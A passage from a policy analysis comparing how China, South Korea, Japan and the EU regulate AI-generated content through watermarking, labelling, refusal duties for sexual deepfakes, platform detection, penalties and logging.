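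The headline experiments also help explain why Chinese illustrators object so strongly to having their work wrongly labeled as AI-generated. If a label lowers trust in accurate headlines, a wrong label on a human drawing could plausibly damage the artist's credibility too. These results may not hold in China, where viewers see labels every day and may have learned to ignore them. Douyin or Rednote could test this by randomly varying the wording of their notices, which would also show whether viewers treat "may be" and "suspected" differently.

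### The European Union's transparency duties

The EU has adopted parts of both the Chinese and the Korean approach. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that software can recognise it, and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. People who use AI for personal purposes have no such duty. China requires every user to declare AI content, while South Korea does not require this of people who only use AI tools.

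| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must identify themselves, professional users must disclose deepfakes, and providers must mark the output of newly launched systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems launched before August, and the ban on AI for non-consensual sexual content begins |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers' deadline for making watermark detection work across companies |

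The EU has stricter requirements for the mark than China does. Providers must use methods that are effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' systems, as far as is technically feasible, and must give people a way to check for the mark. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that neither the law nor C2PA sets numerical thresholds for these requirements. China's standard, by contrast, gives exact letter heights for captions but doesn't require the hidden label to survive a screenshot.

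A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The Asian signatories include NTT and Lenovo. Meta signed with a reservation, warning that a growing array of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land (2026) reported. Meta would have to apply many of those labels itself, but China's experience with notices that viewers can't interpret gives the warning some support.

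The EU's maximum penalty for failing to mark output is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, while South Korea's is about $20,000. But the EU only began enforcing the duty in August, so its larger fines have no record yet either.

### Refusing to generate

For sexual deepfakes, the best rule is for the service to refuse the request, because every other rule acts after the image exists.

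Large providers can restrict their tools under pressure, as X did with Grok and ByteDance did with Seedance, but neither company's announcement shows how many harmful requests still got through. It is reasonable to infer that refusals would reduce the number of victims, but this evidence does not establish that.

The EU now takes this approach. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and of systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide revenue, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers can't sell a system in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

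Posting an ordinary photograph online is not consent to a sexual version of it, and calling the result fictional does not replace consent, as Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*. FaceSwitch would almost certainly break the EU ban if it served Europeans, whereas Japanese officials can only question and advise it.

A provider can't tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person in it agreed to its use. China's consent prompt relies on the user's answer, and the user has every reason to click through. The simplest way to comply with the EU ban is to refuse sexual images of any real person, which also stops consenting adults from making such images of themselves. That loss seems small compared with the harm in the Korean and Japanese cases.

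A duty to refuse has greater drawbacks when governments lengthen the list of outputs a model must refuse, as China has. It is safer when parliament writes a short list, with each output tied to a specific harm, as Japan's planned amendment does for cyberattacks and weapons.

### Detection by platforms

A platform can look for a mark that the developer added to AI-generated content, or it can use a classifier to guess whether AI was used. The choice matters for people who post work made without AI, because a classifier may wrongly flag far more of it. In the earlier example of a platform with nine million daily posts, the average specialised classifier would wrongly flag about 940,000 of the 8.1 million posts made without AI, while a watermark detector with Google's reported error rate of 0.1% would flag about 8,100.

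Some watermark detectors have higher false positive rates. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the error-correcting detectors of TrustMark, a family of openly available watermarks, reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. At those rates, the platform would mislabel between 480,000 and 1.2 million human posts a day. The researchers recommend checking for a specific expected message instead of any mark. They set that check to give, in theory, at most one false positive per million images, or about eight posts a day for each message it looks for.

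A sensible duty would therefore require platforms to read marks, preserve them and show viewers what they indicate, while asking much less of platforms when they have to guess whether content is synthetic. China's 2025 measures come close to this. In the EU, platforms that merely host other people's content have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. This is a weakness because platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, so providers could spend a great deal on C2PA records that platforms then delete.

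Platforms would also need access to the detectors. Google bans bulk checking by software on its public portal, so the portal suits a journalist checking one photograph better than a platform checking millions. OpenAI opened its verification tool to other companies' software in July 2026.

### Penalties for users

Criminal penalties apply whichever tool someone used, and South Korean police have enforced them in many cases. They suit acts whose harm depends on intent, such as humiliating a classmate or staging a fake endorsement. It is less clear whether they deter people, since South Korean offences fell in 2026 from a peak that followed a national scandal.

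Penalties are poorly suited to missing labels. A person who reposts a generated landscape may not know that AI made it, and a fraudster already risks a much heavier penalty for fraud. Chinese practice partly reflects this, since police cases concern false stories rather than missing labels. In the livestreamer case, the Beijing court counted a missing label as one point against the defendant, which seems fairer than punishing the omission alone.

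Europe still needs offences that apply to users alongside its new ban. The AI Act's definition of professional users excludes purely personal activity, so it probably does not cover a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, and his case would depend on national criminal law.

### Registration, logs and reports

Registration gives regulators a list of companies and a chance to inspect them. In China, the related security assessment also gave officials grounds to act against the Sichuan chat program, which had skipped it. But the lists omit services that never apply, and Chinese testers appear to care most about political content. Another government could adopt the register without the approval step by requiring developers to notify it of public launches and provide test accounts. That would avoid giving officials a veto over answers they dislike, though none of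 the three countries has tried exactly this arrangement for frontier models.

Logs help investigators connect a file with the person who requested it, and China's hidden label makes that easier. The EU deliberately avoids this. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should not process information about who created an item in order to mark it. This protects anonymous satirists but makes fraudsters harder to trace.

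A compromise is to keep the mark anonymous and have the provider store its logs separately for a limited time, disclosing them only if a court orders it to. The case for logs is stronger when models act as agents. If the shopkeeper's agent pays the wrong firm, the useful evidence is a record of who gave the instruction, which account the agent used and what it did next. Chinese providers already have to keep logs, but extending that requirement to payments and bookings would go beyond anything in the Asian cases.

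Reporting duties help address officials' limited knowledge of what happens inside the companies, a weakness in all three countries. A useful report on an image generator would state how many requests for sexual images of real people it refused, what share of test requests got through, and how long the company took to answer victims' complaints. An independent tester would have to check the figures, since a company that refuses few requests can also report few problems.

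The argument for reporting is stronger for cyberattacks and unexpected model behaviour, because outsiders may not learn of an incident at all. It is also more speculative, because Japan has only outlined a duty to report these incidents, and neither China's nor South Korea's labelling rules test one.

### Open-weight models, services abroad and shared standards

Open-weight models limit the effect of every duty that depends on a provider. A developer can build a watermark into the model, but anyone with the files can alter the part that adds it, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the system. A watermark in an open model can still help identify output from people who don't remove it.

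According to Reed Smith, the EU's marking duty applies to complete open-source systems but not to separate components such as a model or a dataset. A website that runs an open model for the public therefore has to comply, while a person who runs the same model at home for private use is subject only to laws on what they make or share. South Korea's offence is the clearest example of such a law, since police need not show that any company broke a rule.

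Services abroad pose a similar problem because a foreign company may be technically able to comply but have no reason to. Seedance's overseas version leaves clips unmarked by default, and foreign companies answered only 58% of Korean police requests for data. The EU applies its duties to any provider that offers its system there, wherever the provider is based. Its fines are large enough to matter to a business with European revenue, but not to an anonymous site.

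Shared standards could solve some of these problems. A common format would let a Japanese platform read a label from a Chinese app. One detector that recognised every participating company's watermark would spare journalists separate checks. OCPL argues that international coordination is needed to close the gap that arises when people generate content under one country's rules and post it under another's.

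A standard can't make unwilling companies join. OpenAI's marks don't help identify images from less scrupulous tools, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) points out. Marks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes fakes that carry both a valid signed record and a watermark indicating that AI made them, so a platform that checked only the record would present them as authentic.

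A standard cannot make a missing mark informative unless nearly all genuine content has one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from removing signed metadata would mean treating its absence as suspicious, which would require everyone to attach it to real photographs. Until they do, such a policy would count against a witness who photographed a flood with an old phone that couldn't attach credentials.

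### How far to rely on providers

Supporters of provider duties can point out that Chinese services label far more items than police or human reviewers could check. The ByteDance and Grok cases suggest that a public reprimand or the threat of a ban can influence companies even without a fine. Automatic marking also requires nothing from ordinary users, who often forget to declare their use of AI.

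Sceptics can object that the system burdens honest people more than deceivers. Illustrators wrongly marked as AI users have to defend their work, while anyone who wants to deceive people can buy a cheap removal tool. The experiments also suggest that honest people who label accurate work may lose some of their audience's trust in it.

Providers can add invisible marks cheaply, and these marks burden honest users much less than captions or classifiers do. China's experience supports requiring them for images, audio and video, as long as nobody assumes an unmarked file is genuine. It does not support requiring platforms to catch every fake. It also gives little reason to expect labels to stop fraud or sexual abuse, which model refusals and criminal law are better suited to address.

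How much model refusals could achieve depends on which tools offenders use. If most fake nudes of schoolchildren come from a few commercial apps, blocking those apps would prevent many of them. If most come from open-weight models on home computers, stopping them will fall mainly to the police. Japanese police often can't establish how someone made an image, so their figures don't yet show which is more common. Recording the app or model whenever a suspect names one would be an easy first step.
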